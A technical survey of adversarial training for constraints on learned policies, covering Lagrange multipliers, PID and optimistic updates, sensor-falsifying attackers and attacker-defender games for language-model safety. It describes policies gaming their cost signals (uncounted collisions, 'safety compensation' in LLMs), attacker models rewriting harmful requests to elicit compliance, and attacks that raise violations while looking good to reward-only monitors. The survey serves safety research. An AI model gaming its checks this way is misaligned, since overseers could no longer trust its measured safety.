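# Adversarial training for behavioural constraints on learned policies, and how it is gamed

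## Constraints on a learned policy, and the adversaries that enforce them

Adversarial training for behavioural constraints is a family of methods for making a machine-learned system follow rules while it learns a task. One component learns the task. A second, the adversary, is rewarded whenever the first breaks a rule or fails a test of one, and the two train against each other. A rule might limit how often a robot bumps into things or require a chatbot to refuse help with a crime.

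The component that learns the task is a policy, a function that maps what a system observes to what it does. The function is now usually a neural network. A legged robot's policy takes in joint angles and returns motor commands. A language model is also a policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) describes it as mapping each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. If the model can also call software tools, those calls are additional actions.

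Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy observes a state s and picks an action a, and a program returns a number, the reward R(s, a). One run from start to finish is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ slightly below 1. J_R(π) is the average return of a policy π, and training changes the policy network's parameters to raise it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in these terms, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. A reward model, a network trained on human preferences, scores the finished response.

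Designers can bring in a rule as a second number. The cost C(s, a) counts violations, J_C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, and the budget d is the amount of expected cost that the designers allow. The problem is then

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

This set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process, and it can have several costs, each with its own budget. The choice of cost strongly affects whether anyone can set a sensible budget. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) recommends costs that equal 1 when a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, because the budget is then a frequency, such as "on forbidden terrain in at most 1% of steps".

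### Two senses of reward shaping

The older way to steer a policy is reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward. The name covers two practices, only one of which can enforce a rule.

The first practice is meant to speed up learning. A robot rewarded only for reaching its destination gets no feedback until it happens to get there, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. The robot can then learn to collect these rewards without ever reaching the destination. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a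 bonus of 3. A step forward therefore nets +2 and a step back −1, so a policy that moves back and forth between two states gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, its total eventually exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give each state s a potential Φ(s), something like its height on a map, and pay for each move from s to s′ the discounted difference

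F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, a step back now reduces the reward by an extra 3, so the round trip gains nothing from the bonus. For the proof, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Adding F changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the ranking of actions doesn't change, and neither does the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling it by a positive factor may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

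This guarantee works against anyone who wants to enforce a constraint, because if the best policy for the original reward drives through pedestrians, the best policy for the shaped reward does too.

The second practice is to subtract penalties with fixed weights, R′ = R − wC, which does change the optimal policy. Robotics mostly uses this approach. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have used simple direct shaping terms that lack the invariance property. Fixed penalties are therefore the natural baseline for judging any adversarial method.

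Their weakness is that somebody has to find a weight w that works. Roy and colleagues measured how hard that is on a navigation task with up to three requirements: keep a marker in view 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate policy for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced policies that met it, and many of those policies also navigated well. When the lava requirement was added, 2 of 49 policies met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 policies did. A finer grid might have found some, but each point on the grid requires a full training run.

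Sometimes no fixed penalty weight gives the right solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which x lies between 0 and π/2 and the goal is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below some limit ε. The right answer is the point where sin x equals ε. If a penalty c·sin x replaces the limit, the minimum is at π/2 for any c below 1, the same as with no limit. For any c above 1 it jumps to 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of the objective. No value of c gives the right answer. The same problem can arise for a policy that picks between two actions, since a fixed weight generally favours one of them even when the best policy within the limit is a mixture. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a correct weight does exist in convex problems, but one has to know it, and training a neural network is rarely a convex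 problem.

They have a further complaint that I think deserves more attention than the mathematics usually leaves for it.

A policy either stays within a budget or exceeds it, so anyone can check whether it complies, and any loosening of the budget is visible. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the rule, but it passes for routine tuning. Under a penalty, a language model meant to produce no unsafe responses may end up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, without anyone having stated that trade-off. However, constrained problems can be hard to solve, and a policy that meets a limit on the training data may exceed it on new data.

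### What the adversary controls

Adversarial methods replace the fixed weight with an opponent. Their general form is

max over π, min over z in Z, of G(π, z),

where G is the policy's score, z is whatever the adversary controls, and Z is the set of choices open to it. The policy is worth what it scores against the worst z. Much depends on Z, because a violation that no z in Z can bring out costs the policy nothing.

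In the simplest version, z is the penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The score is J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ at least 0. If the policy exceeds its budget, the adversary can raise λ without limit and push the score towards minus infinity. If the policy is under budget, the adversary's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only J_R. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the budget, so the max-min problem is equivalent to the constrained problem. In the navigation task, the multiplier on lava rises while the agent spends more than 1% of its time there.

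The adversary can instead control the environment or the sensors. For example, a second network might decide when and how hard to push a simulated walking robot, within limits the designers set, and the robot's policy has to keep it upright under the worst pushes those limits allow.

A third option is to let the adversary supply the reward. The adversary is a discriminator, a network trained to tell the policy's movements from recorded ones, and the reward rises as the two become harder to tell apart. A limp that never appears in the recordings then lowers the reward, even though nobody wrote a penalty for limping. This method comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a discriminator. Roy and colleagues point out that those networks are trained with the same alternating updates as a policy and its multipliers.

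With language models, the adversary controls the input text. An attacker model rewrites a harmful request, perhaps as a scene in a play, and a defender model has to answer without doing harm. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a strict max-min form, in which the defender maximises a reward and the attacker minimises it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the two models separate rewards that are not exact opposites, for a reason related to gaming.

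Training rarely computes the inner minimum in any of these versions. It updates the policy and the adversary in turn or together, so the policy trains against the adversary's current choice, which may be far from the worst case for the policy.

### Gaming from either side

Gaming means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Both players can do it.

A policy games its adversary when it passes the test and still breaks the rule. Suppose a robot's cost counts only the collisions that its bumper registers. A policy that knocks things over with the robot's arm has zero cost, and a multiplier that reacts to that cost will also fall to zero. Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can also teach a policy to end the episode early, since it receives no more penalties after that. Gaming is easier when another model does the scoring. Paulus and colleagues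 argue that judges which give a single response an absolute safety score are vulnerable because no ground truth exists to calibrate them, and they use a judge that compares two responses instead.

The adversary games the training when it earns reward without exposing a real violation. Paulus and colleagues observe that in a strict zero-sum game, an attacker can win by getting the defender to produce harmless gibberish, which the judge counts as neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. They argue that a defender trained this way will not be robust, so they instead reward the attacker for provoking a good-quality response of the wrong kind, which means compliance when the original request was harmful and a polite deflection when it was harmless. An attacker could still turn a harmless question into a harmful one and score when the defender rightly declines. A separate check therefore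 compares each rewritten prompt with the original, and an attack that changes the meaning can never score higher than one that keeps it.

A policy that games the test makes the measured number of violations too low, while an adversary that games it can make the number too high. In the second case, training effort goes into fixing behaviour that never violated the constraint.

### On average, or every time

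The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits an average, but many rules that people care about are not about averages. For example, a policy that has no collisions in 99 episodes and 100 collisions in the next exactly meets an average limit of one collision per episode.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to state a safety constraint. Besides the expected total, three matter most here: a chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state; a limit on each episode's total cost that must hold with probability 1; and a limit that must hold with probability 1 at every step. The right choice depends on the quantity being limited. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) suggests whole-episode budgets for quantities such as energy consumption and per-step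 limits for avoiding accidents.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per episode can replace a chance constraint, but it also rules out some policies that the chance constraint would allow. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding that number to 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain one. But a policy that fails in only 0.5% of episodes, and takes ten unsafe steps in each failure, has an expected count of 0.05, five times the limit.

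Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with the chance constraint directly, requiring the robot to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe violates the constraint during training by no more than a margin that depends on the bias in the training estimates and on a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of trial runs grows. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though they say the practical version does not meet some of the assumptions behind the proofs.

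Language models add a complication because their learned costs can be negative. Peng and colleagues call a response safe when its cost is at most 0, and note that the usual method requires only the average cost to be at most 0. Two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5 and pass, although the second is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation" and observed it in practice. They started from a model whose average cost was already under the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training on the average constraint made it no safer. Their fix is to replace every negative cost with 0 before averaging. An average of non-negative numbers can be 0 only if practically all of them are 0, so requiring an average of 0 becomes a rule for every response. Training with this cost reduced the number of unsafe responses but did not fully meet the strict rule, which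 Peng and colleagues describe as extremely hard and perhaps impossible to satisfy. The rule also covers only the prompts in the dataset, as scored by the cost model.

The same distinction also appears in the theory of attacker and defender games. *Chasing Moving Targets* claims that a defender at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, responds safely to any prompt from the attacker. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, interpret that guarantee as holding only in expectation. They derive a guarantee for every response by also requiring the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If each prompt has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal, an optimal defender gives no probability to any answer that scores worse, so it never answers unsafely.

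That argument doesn't involve the attacker, because it assumes a defender that is already optimal on every prompt. A real defender trains on the prompts its attacker writes. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in alternation. The guarantee for every response therefore holds at the equilibrium but does not carry over to the trained model.

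## Adaptive penalties: the Lagrange multiplier as an opponent

With a Lagrange multiplier as the adversary, the designers choose the budget d and training looks for the penalty weight λ.

The game is

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

and each player's move follows from this formula. For the policy, multiplying out gives J_R − λJ_C + λd, and the last term stays the same whatever the policy does. J_R and J_C are both sums over the steps of an episode, so the policy faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward R − λC, and any standard algorithm can work on it. For the multiplier, L is a straight line with slope −(J_C − d). The adversary wants L to be low, so it moves λ against the slope, but never below 0:

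λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is the step size.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes a full round of training. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, records rewards and costs, and uses the average cost per episode as its estimate of J_C. It then updates the multiplier λ. If the budget is 25, the estimate is 40 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. Next, the policy network takes a gradient step that raises J_R − λJ_C. Stooke and colleagues divide this objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause huge steps. They also train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, since a single prediction of R − λC would go out of date whenever λ changed.

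### Two actions and a budget

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. The best policy within the budget picks A 30% of the time. If p is the probability of A, then

L = p − λ(p − 0.3) = p(1 − λ) + 0.3λ.

The best choice is p = 1 for any λ below 1 and p = 0 for any λ above 1. When λ is exactly 1, every p scores 0.3. Therefore, no fixed penalty makes the 30% policy the unique best choice.

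If λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the policy switches to its best response in every round, the policy picks A at first. The cost is then 0.7 over budget, so λ rises by 0.07 a round and reaches 1.05 after 15 rounds. The policy switches to B, which puts the cost 0.3 under budget, and λ falls by 0.03 a round until it drops below 1 and the policy returns to A. From then on, λ stays between 0.97 and 1.07, and the policy picks A in 3 rounds out of every 10.

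The average over these later rounds is exactly the budget, but no single round has a policy that anyone wanted. In each round the policy either always chooses A or always chooses B, so stopping training leaves one of those two policies.

The example also shows that the policy has to exceed its cost limit before λ can reach the right weight. As long as λ doesn't hit its floor at 0, it equals the step size times the total excess so far. To bring λ up to 1, the policy has to exceed the limit by a total of 10 units, which is why the average cost over the whole run is still 0.40 after 100 rounds and 0.31 after 1,000. With a step size of 0.01, the excess would have to be 100 units. That hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal if each unit is damage to a real robot.

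### Problems that no weighting solves

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a case with more structure than the previous example, which might seem contrived because A's reward and cost are the same number. An agent patrols three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. Flipping a fair coin between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

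These requirements are minimums, so the multipliers act as bonuses. The agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to R0 whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two regions. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the region with that bonus forever. If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, whether or not it meets the requirements.

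This happens generally because an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while a constrained problem often needs a policy that does. If such a problem has a correct multiplier, several policies must tie for the highest L at that value. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that the minimum over λ of max over π of L equals the best reward achievable within the constraints. In the two-action example, this minimum is 0.3, at λ = 1. Designers who find the correct multiplier can therefore work out the best achievable reward, but they may still not know which policy achieves it.

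Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make λ an extra input to the policy instead of looking for a single fixed behaviour. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and the policy learns a best response to each. After training, the algorithm keeps adjusting λ according to how much time the agent has recently spent in each region, and the policy changes its behaviour when λ crosses 1. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1, and that the average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far any single step can be from its requirement. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy meets every requirement by some margin. They tested the method on a larger map where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

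The usual method, which updates the policy and λ together, also switches back and forth, but more slowly, because the network has to relearn its best response each time. In a run on the three-region problem, λ₁ passed 1 at about the 382,000th short trial, but the policy did not change until about the 390,000th.

I would be cautious about using this remedy for safety rules. The program has to keep measuring the constraint cost after deployment, and the guarantee covers only the long-run average. That is fine for a patrol schedule, but a rule against collisions would then allow a period of frequent collisions if a careful period followed.

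### What the multiplier saves

How useful multipliers are in practice depends on how much hand-tuning they replace. In their largest grid search, Roy and colleagues tried 343 settings, with 3 million training steps for each, and found no policy that worked after about a billion steps in total.

The constrained method eventually did much better. When Roy and colleagues imposed their constraints one at a time, the agent learned to navigate and met the constraint in a single run of 3 million steps. With five constraints together, the agent met all of them but never learned to navigate. It had settled into a trivial behaviour, and almost any change to it broke a constraint.

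The solution was to make success a constraint too, by requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The multiplier on this constraint grows while the agent fails, which pushes the agent to learn the task, breaking other rules for a while. The other multipliers then bring its behaviour back within the limits. Learning was faster still when the success multiplier could also raise the weight on the main reward, which gives feedback at every step. With this change, the agent solved the task under all five constraints in runs of 10 million steps. The method also worked with four constraints on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, but training took up to 50 million steps.

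A second problem arises when a constraint takes a long time to satisfy. Roy and colleagues simulated this with an impossible rule, never touching the ground, which they replaced with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the updates had wrecked the agent's networks, and the agent's performance collapsed. They fixed this by normalising the weights on the reward and constraints to add up to 1, which stops the total from growing without limit but still lets one constraint dominate the others.

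A multiplier replaces the search over penalty weights, but designers still have to choose the step size, the normalisation and sometimes an extra constraint.

### Overshoot and oscillation

A neural network can't reach its best response immediately, so λ passes the right value while the policy is still over budget. λ keeps rising until the cost comes down to the budget, and by then the penalty is so heavy that the policy goes on cutting its cost even though this lowers its reward. λ then falls, but it passes the right value again before the policy has adjusted. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost overshoot or oscillate in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, in which simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards.

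The two-action game shows why this happens. Write x = p − 0.3 and y = λ − 1 for the two players' distances from the solution. Then L = 0.3 − xy. If both players take small gradient steps, x changes in proportion to −y and y in proportion to x, so the pair (x, y) moves at right angles to the line joining it to the solution. This makes the pair circle the solution. With steps of size η, each update also multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², so the pair slowly spirals outwards until p reaches 0 or 1.

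A larger step size for λ helps with real policies, up to a point. Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of step sizes on a four-legged robot with 12 joints. As the step size grew, the oscillations became smaller and shorter and eventually disappeared, but the policy also lost much of its reward. The cost estimates are noisy, so a fast multiplier swung between almost no penalty and a penalty that outweighed the task reward.

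#### PID control

Their own solution comes from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and slow oscillation is a familiar fault of badly tuned integral controllers. The standard improvement is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. Let Δ = J_C − d be the current violation, I the running sum of violations (never below 0), and D the increase in cost since the last round, or 0 if the cost fell. Then

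λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D),

with three constants that the designers choose. Setting K_P and K_D to 0 gives back the ordinary multiplier.

The proportional term changes λ as soon as the cost crosses the budget, before the sum has built up or run down. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing, possibly before any violation. In the experiments, proportional control removed most of the oscillation on the four-legged robot and kept rewards high over a much wider range of K_I. It reached combinations of high reward and low total violation that the ordinary multiplier did not reach at any step size tested. Derivative control removed the initial overshoot and slowed the rise in cost towards the limit.

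With any Lagrange multiplier, multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the right λ ten times larger, and controller settings that worked before no longer do. Stooke and colleagues also addressed this problem, by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. On a simple robot, this made training almost identical whether they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

#### Optimistic updates

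PID control changes only how the multiplier is updated, whereas *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) changes the updates of both the policy and the multiplier. The paper distinguishes convergence on average, which standard methods guarantee when the game has a suitable convex form, from convergence of the last policy, which is the one people use. Averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't average their behaviour, so averaging doesn't solve the problem for neural network policies.

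In an optimistic update, each player replaces its current gradient g_k with 2g_k − g_{k−1}. This estimates the next gradient by assuming it will change by the same amount as last time. When the players circle the solution, the gradient keeps turning, and the extrapolated gradient points slightly inwards. In the two-action game with small steps, ordinary updates increase the distance from the solution by a factor of about 1 + η²/2 per round, and optimistic updates by both players shrink it at about the same rate. If only one player is optimistic, the two effects cancel and the players keep circling. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player is not enough in some games.

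This result doesn't count against PID control. Algebraically, an optimistic multiplier is equivalent to a multiplier with proportional and integral control and K_P = K_I. Stooke and colleagues used much larger proportional terms, for example K_P = 1 with K_I = 0.01, and in the two-action game any K_P above K_I damps the circling if the steps are small. The two-action game is weak evidence about games with many constraints and neural networks, where only experiments can settle which method works better.

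For those experiments, Moskovitz and colleagues chose five simulated control tasks with budgets that make standard methods oscillate. In one of them, a two-legged walker has to walk while keeping its height below a limit. With the ordinary multiplier, the policy alternated during training between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. With optimistic updates, it learned to walk on its knees. The averages over several runs looked smooth because different runs were at different points in their cycles. The curves of Roy and colleagues, which average five runs, therefore warrant some caution.

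On all five tasks, the optimistic method ended with a higher score than the ordinary multiplier, PID control and a fixed weight set to the average of the learned multipliers. The score was the task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the budget. However, Moskovitz and colleagues picked the tasks because they cause oscillation. Their convergence proof covers the convex form of the problem, and they acknowledge having no theory for the version with neural networks. That version must also keep a copy of the previous value network to compute both gradients from the same batch of experience.

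Oscillation is worst for intermediate budgets. Suppose the cost always lies between 0 and B. With a budget of 0, J_C − d is never negative, so λ never falls and the constraint gradually comes to dominate. With a budget of B, λ never rises and only the reward counts. In either case one objective dominates, and the problem is close to an ordinary one. With a budget in between, λ can both rise and fall. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the budgets in an established set of constrained tasks had been extreme enough to avoid oscillation, so good results on those tasks are weak evidence about harder settings. A budget of 1% of steps, as in the lava requirement, is also close to an extreme, which may partly explain why an ordinary multiplier was enough for Roy and colleagues.

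#### Moving the budget

*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) addresses a different failure, in which a policy meets its constraint early and then gets stuck with a low reward. The method, ACPO, starts with a generous cost budget and alternates between two stages. The first maximises reward within the current budget. The second minimises cost while keeping reward at least as high as the first stage achieved, and the resulting cost becomes the next budget. If the process settles above the intended budget, a third stage looks for the nearest policy that meets a tighter one. Ma and colleagues call the method adversarial because the two alternating stages have opposing aims. The implementation keeps the policy within each limit using a barrier, a penalty that grows steeply near the limit, rather than a Lagrange multiplier.

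They compared ACPO with four other methods on navigation tasks with a budget of 25, using five training runs per task. The table gives the average results for ACPO and for the one method with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | ACPO reward | ACPO cost | Multiplier reward | Multiplier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reach goals | 26.5 | 26.9 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| Car, drive in a circle | 14.0 | 24.3 | 13.1 | 151.6 |
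| Point robot, reach goals | 22.4 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 33.5 |
| Point robot, move in a circle | 27.1 | 1.1 | 24.8 | 92.0 |

The multiplier did very badly on the circle tasks, where its costs varied enormously between runs, but it was the only one of the five methods to meet the budget in the first task. Ma and colleagues rate a cost as better the closer it is to 25 from either side, so they prefer their own 26.9 to the multiplier's 21.0. If 25 is supposed to be a limit, 21.0 seems the better result, because 26.9 exceeds it. ACPO also did poorly in the last row, where it used hardly any of its budget and earned less reward than the other three methods.

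The best evidence for ACPO comes from a simulated four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands under several limits. All the methods met the limits. ACPO's reward was 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the Lagrange multiplier method and 0.86 for a method that tightened the budget on a fixed schedule. The scheduled method lost reward as its budget shrank, while ACPO's second stage protects the reward already gained.

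### Multipliers for language models

Designers can use the same game on a language model by replacing collisions with a learned cost for each response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty makes the multiplier easier to adjust because the best response to λ is then a smooth mixture.

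In the two-action example, suppose the original model picks A and B equally often and β is 0.1. The best response picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^((λ−1)/β)), which is 0.3 when λ is about 1.085. A fixed weight can now give the right policy, but it has to be accurate. At λ = 1 the policy picks A half the time, and at λ = 1.2 only 12% of the time. *One-Shot Safety Alignment* (2024) takes advantage of this smoothness by computing the best multiplier first and then training the model once with that weight, which avoids alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier.

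None of this helps if the constraint is too weak. In the "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues observed, the average cost is below the threshold even though many responses are unsafe, so λ falls towards 0 and the penalty on unsafe responses fades with it. Their stricter rule, which applies to each response individually, corresponds to the budget of 0 described above. A multiplier on this rule can't oscillate because it can never fall, but a few unsafe responses that training fails to eliminate can make it grow without limit, as the impossible rule did for Roy and colleagues.

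### How a policy games a multiplier

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward the policy loses per unit of violation, so the policy learns to commit violations that gain more than λ per unit. It uses its allowance on the violations that gain the most reward per unit, which may not be the mildest. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves time in every episode but causes a crash in 1 episode out of 1,000, and each crash counts as 500 units. The shortcut averages 0.5 units per episode, which is within a limit of 1. The crashes may barely affect training, because about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain none, and λ falls after each of those batches.

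Binary costs have a related weakness. A light touch and a hard collision both cost 1, so a policy allowed to collide in 1% of steps can make all of those collisions hard. Designers can give severe collisions their own cost and a much smaller budget, but this adds another constraint, and there will be few severe collisions from which to estimate their rate.

Risk-sensitive constraints apply the budget to the worst episodes instead of to the average over all episodes. A common choice is conditional value at risk, for example the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes. A tenth of the delivery robot's worst 1% are crashes, so its conditional value at risk is 50, and λ rises steeply if the budget is 1. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same, but a batch of 100 episodes now supplies only one episode for the estimate, which makes the multiplier much noisier.

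A per-episode constraint counts an episode as 1 if its total cost exceeds a limit and as 0 otherwise, and the budget becomes the share of episodes that may exceed the limit. Mestres and colleagues' whole-episode safety requirement is a constraint of this kind, in which any unsafe state counts as a failure. The delivery robot would still pass if the budget were 1% of episodes, so the designers have to set the share low enough for the harm involved. This kind of constraint also creates a new loophole, because further violations don't count once an episode has exceeded the limit. The policy needs to observe how much of the limit it has already used, since the right action late in an episode can depend on that. Neither kind of constraint helps with dangerous situations that never occur in training, unless another adversary disturbs the environment to create them.

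A multiplier can't respond to violations that the cost function misses, such as the arm's collisions in the bumper example. The walker that learned to move on its knees kept its height under the limit, which was all the cost function measured. If its designers had also wanted a normal gait, no value of λ would have produced one. Roy and colleagues warn that badly chosen cost functions can lead to unforeseen behaviour, as badly chosen rewards do. Designers can watch the trained policy and write a new cost for each loophole they find, but with only five constraints, Roy and colleagues' agent already needed extra help to learn its task. A cost for something like a natural gait is hard to write at all, so a network has to learn it from examples.

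## Adversaries that disturb the environment or the sensors

A second adversary can create dangerous situations that a policy trained with only a multiplier would never encounter. It might push the robot, change how the ground responds to a step, or falsify the sensor readings.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known example that dealt with uncertainty about the environment's dynamics. In the basic, zero-sum version, the adversary learns which disturbances lower the policy's reward, and the policy learns to cope with them. This makes the policy hard to stop from doing its task, but it may do little to enforce a constraint such as a speed limit. The easiest way to lower a robot's reward is often to slow it down or get it lost, and a robot that has been slowed down rarely exceeds the limit.

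### Why a policy within its budget is fragile

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain why small disturbances can do so much damage. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the budget. Every tempting policy exceeds the budget, because no policy within the budget can earn more than the best one.

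They also prove that if tempting policies exist, the best policy within the budget uses all of it. A policy with some budget left could follow a tempting policy in a small share of episodes and earn more reward. Training therefore pushes the policy to the limit, where any error in the wrong direction causes a violation.

A policy can be close to violating a constraint even if its measured cost is zero. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. The robot does best by running just below the speed limit. If the speed reading is slightly too low, the robot speeds up and may break the limit at every step.

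### Falsifying the sensor readings

In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false reading s̃ at every step. Each coordinate of s̃ may differ from the true one by at most ε. The policy chooses its action based on s̃, but the robot's next state still depends on the true state s.

Their max-cost attacker uses a critic, a network Q_c(s, a) that predicts the total future cost of taking action a in state s. The attacker looks for

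the s̃ within ε of s that maximises the average of Q_c(s, a) over the actions a that the policy takes when it sees s̃.

Both networks are differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how the predicted cost changes with each coordinate of the reading. It moves the reading in the direction that raises that predicted cost, up to the bound. The max-reward attacker does the same with a critic that predicts reward.

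An adversary can push the victim over its budget by choosing false readings that maximise the victim's reward. This follows from the argument about tempting policies, because if the readings lift the reward above the best that is possible within the budget, the resulting behaviour must exceed the budget. The attack is also hard to notice, since an operator who monitors only the reward sees a robot that is doing well.

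Liu and colleagues compared these attackers with an older one that picks the sensor reading that most changes the policy's action probabilities. The older attack lowered reward effectively but caused few violations, probably because the attacked robot stayed away from the dangerous regions. In a task where a car had to drive in a circle without leaving a safe zone, it caused fewer violations than random noise. It became more effective if it acted only when the predicted cost was already high.

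The difference was largest for the running car, with ε = 0.05. Its average cost per episode was 0.16 without an attack and 3.7 under the improved version of the older attack. Under the max-cost attack it was 184.0, and the reward rose from 561 to 625.

#### Training against the attacker

To train a robust policy, Liu and colleagues run episodes in which the policy sees only the attacker's false readings. They use the resulting rewards and costs to update the policy and its multiplier, with PID control for the multiplier. They then update the attacker's critics and begin the next round. They start with a small bound ε and increase it during training, because a strong attacker at the outset could keep the policy from exploring at all.

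The table compares policies trained without disturbances to policies trained against the max-cost attacker. The rewards are from episodes without an attack. ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged "ant".

| Task | Normal training: reward | Normal training: cost, max-cost attack | Adversarial training: reward | Adversarial training: cost, max-cost attack | Adversarial training: cost, max-reward attack |
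|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 560.9 | 184.0 | 505.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone, run | 346.1 | 79.0 | 263.2 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant, run | 703.1 | 65.6 | 615.4 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car, circle | 446.8 | 38.6 | 270.3 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone, circle | 706.9 | 24.1 | 309.8 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant, circle | 186.7 | 67.4 | 121.6 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

Adversarial training removed most of the violations in every task, but it also reduced the undisturbed reward by between 10% and 56%, and by at least a third in each of the circle tasks. Liu and colleagues describe the rewards as high in most tasks, which seems generous given that a drone lost more than half of its reward.

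Training with random noise worked less well than training against the attacker. A running car trained with random errors of the same size still had a cost of 183.8 under the max-cost attack. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the policy's actions similar for similar readings. These policies often kept more of their reward, but most remained unsafe under attack. When the max-cost or max-reward attacker supplied the readings for the penalty, some policies learned nothing and stood almost still. They had a reward near 0 and, in most cases, a cost of 0, so a low cost means little unless the reward is also acceptable.

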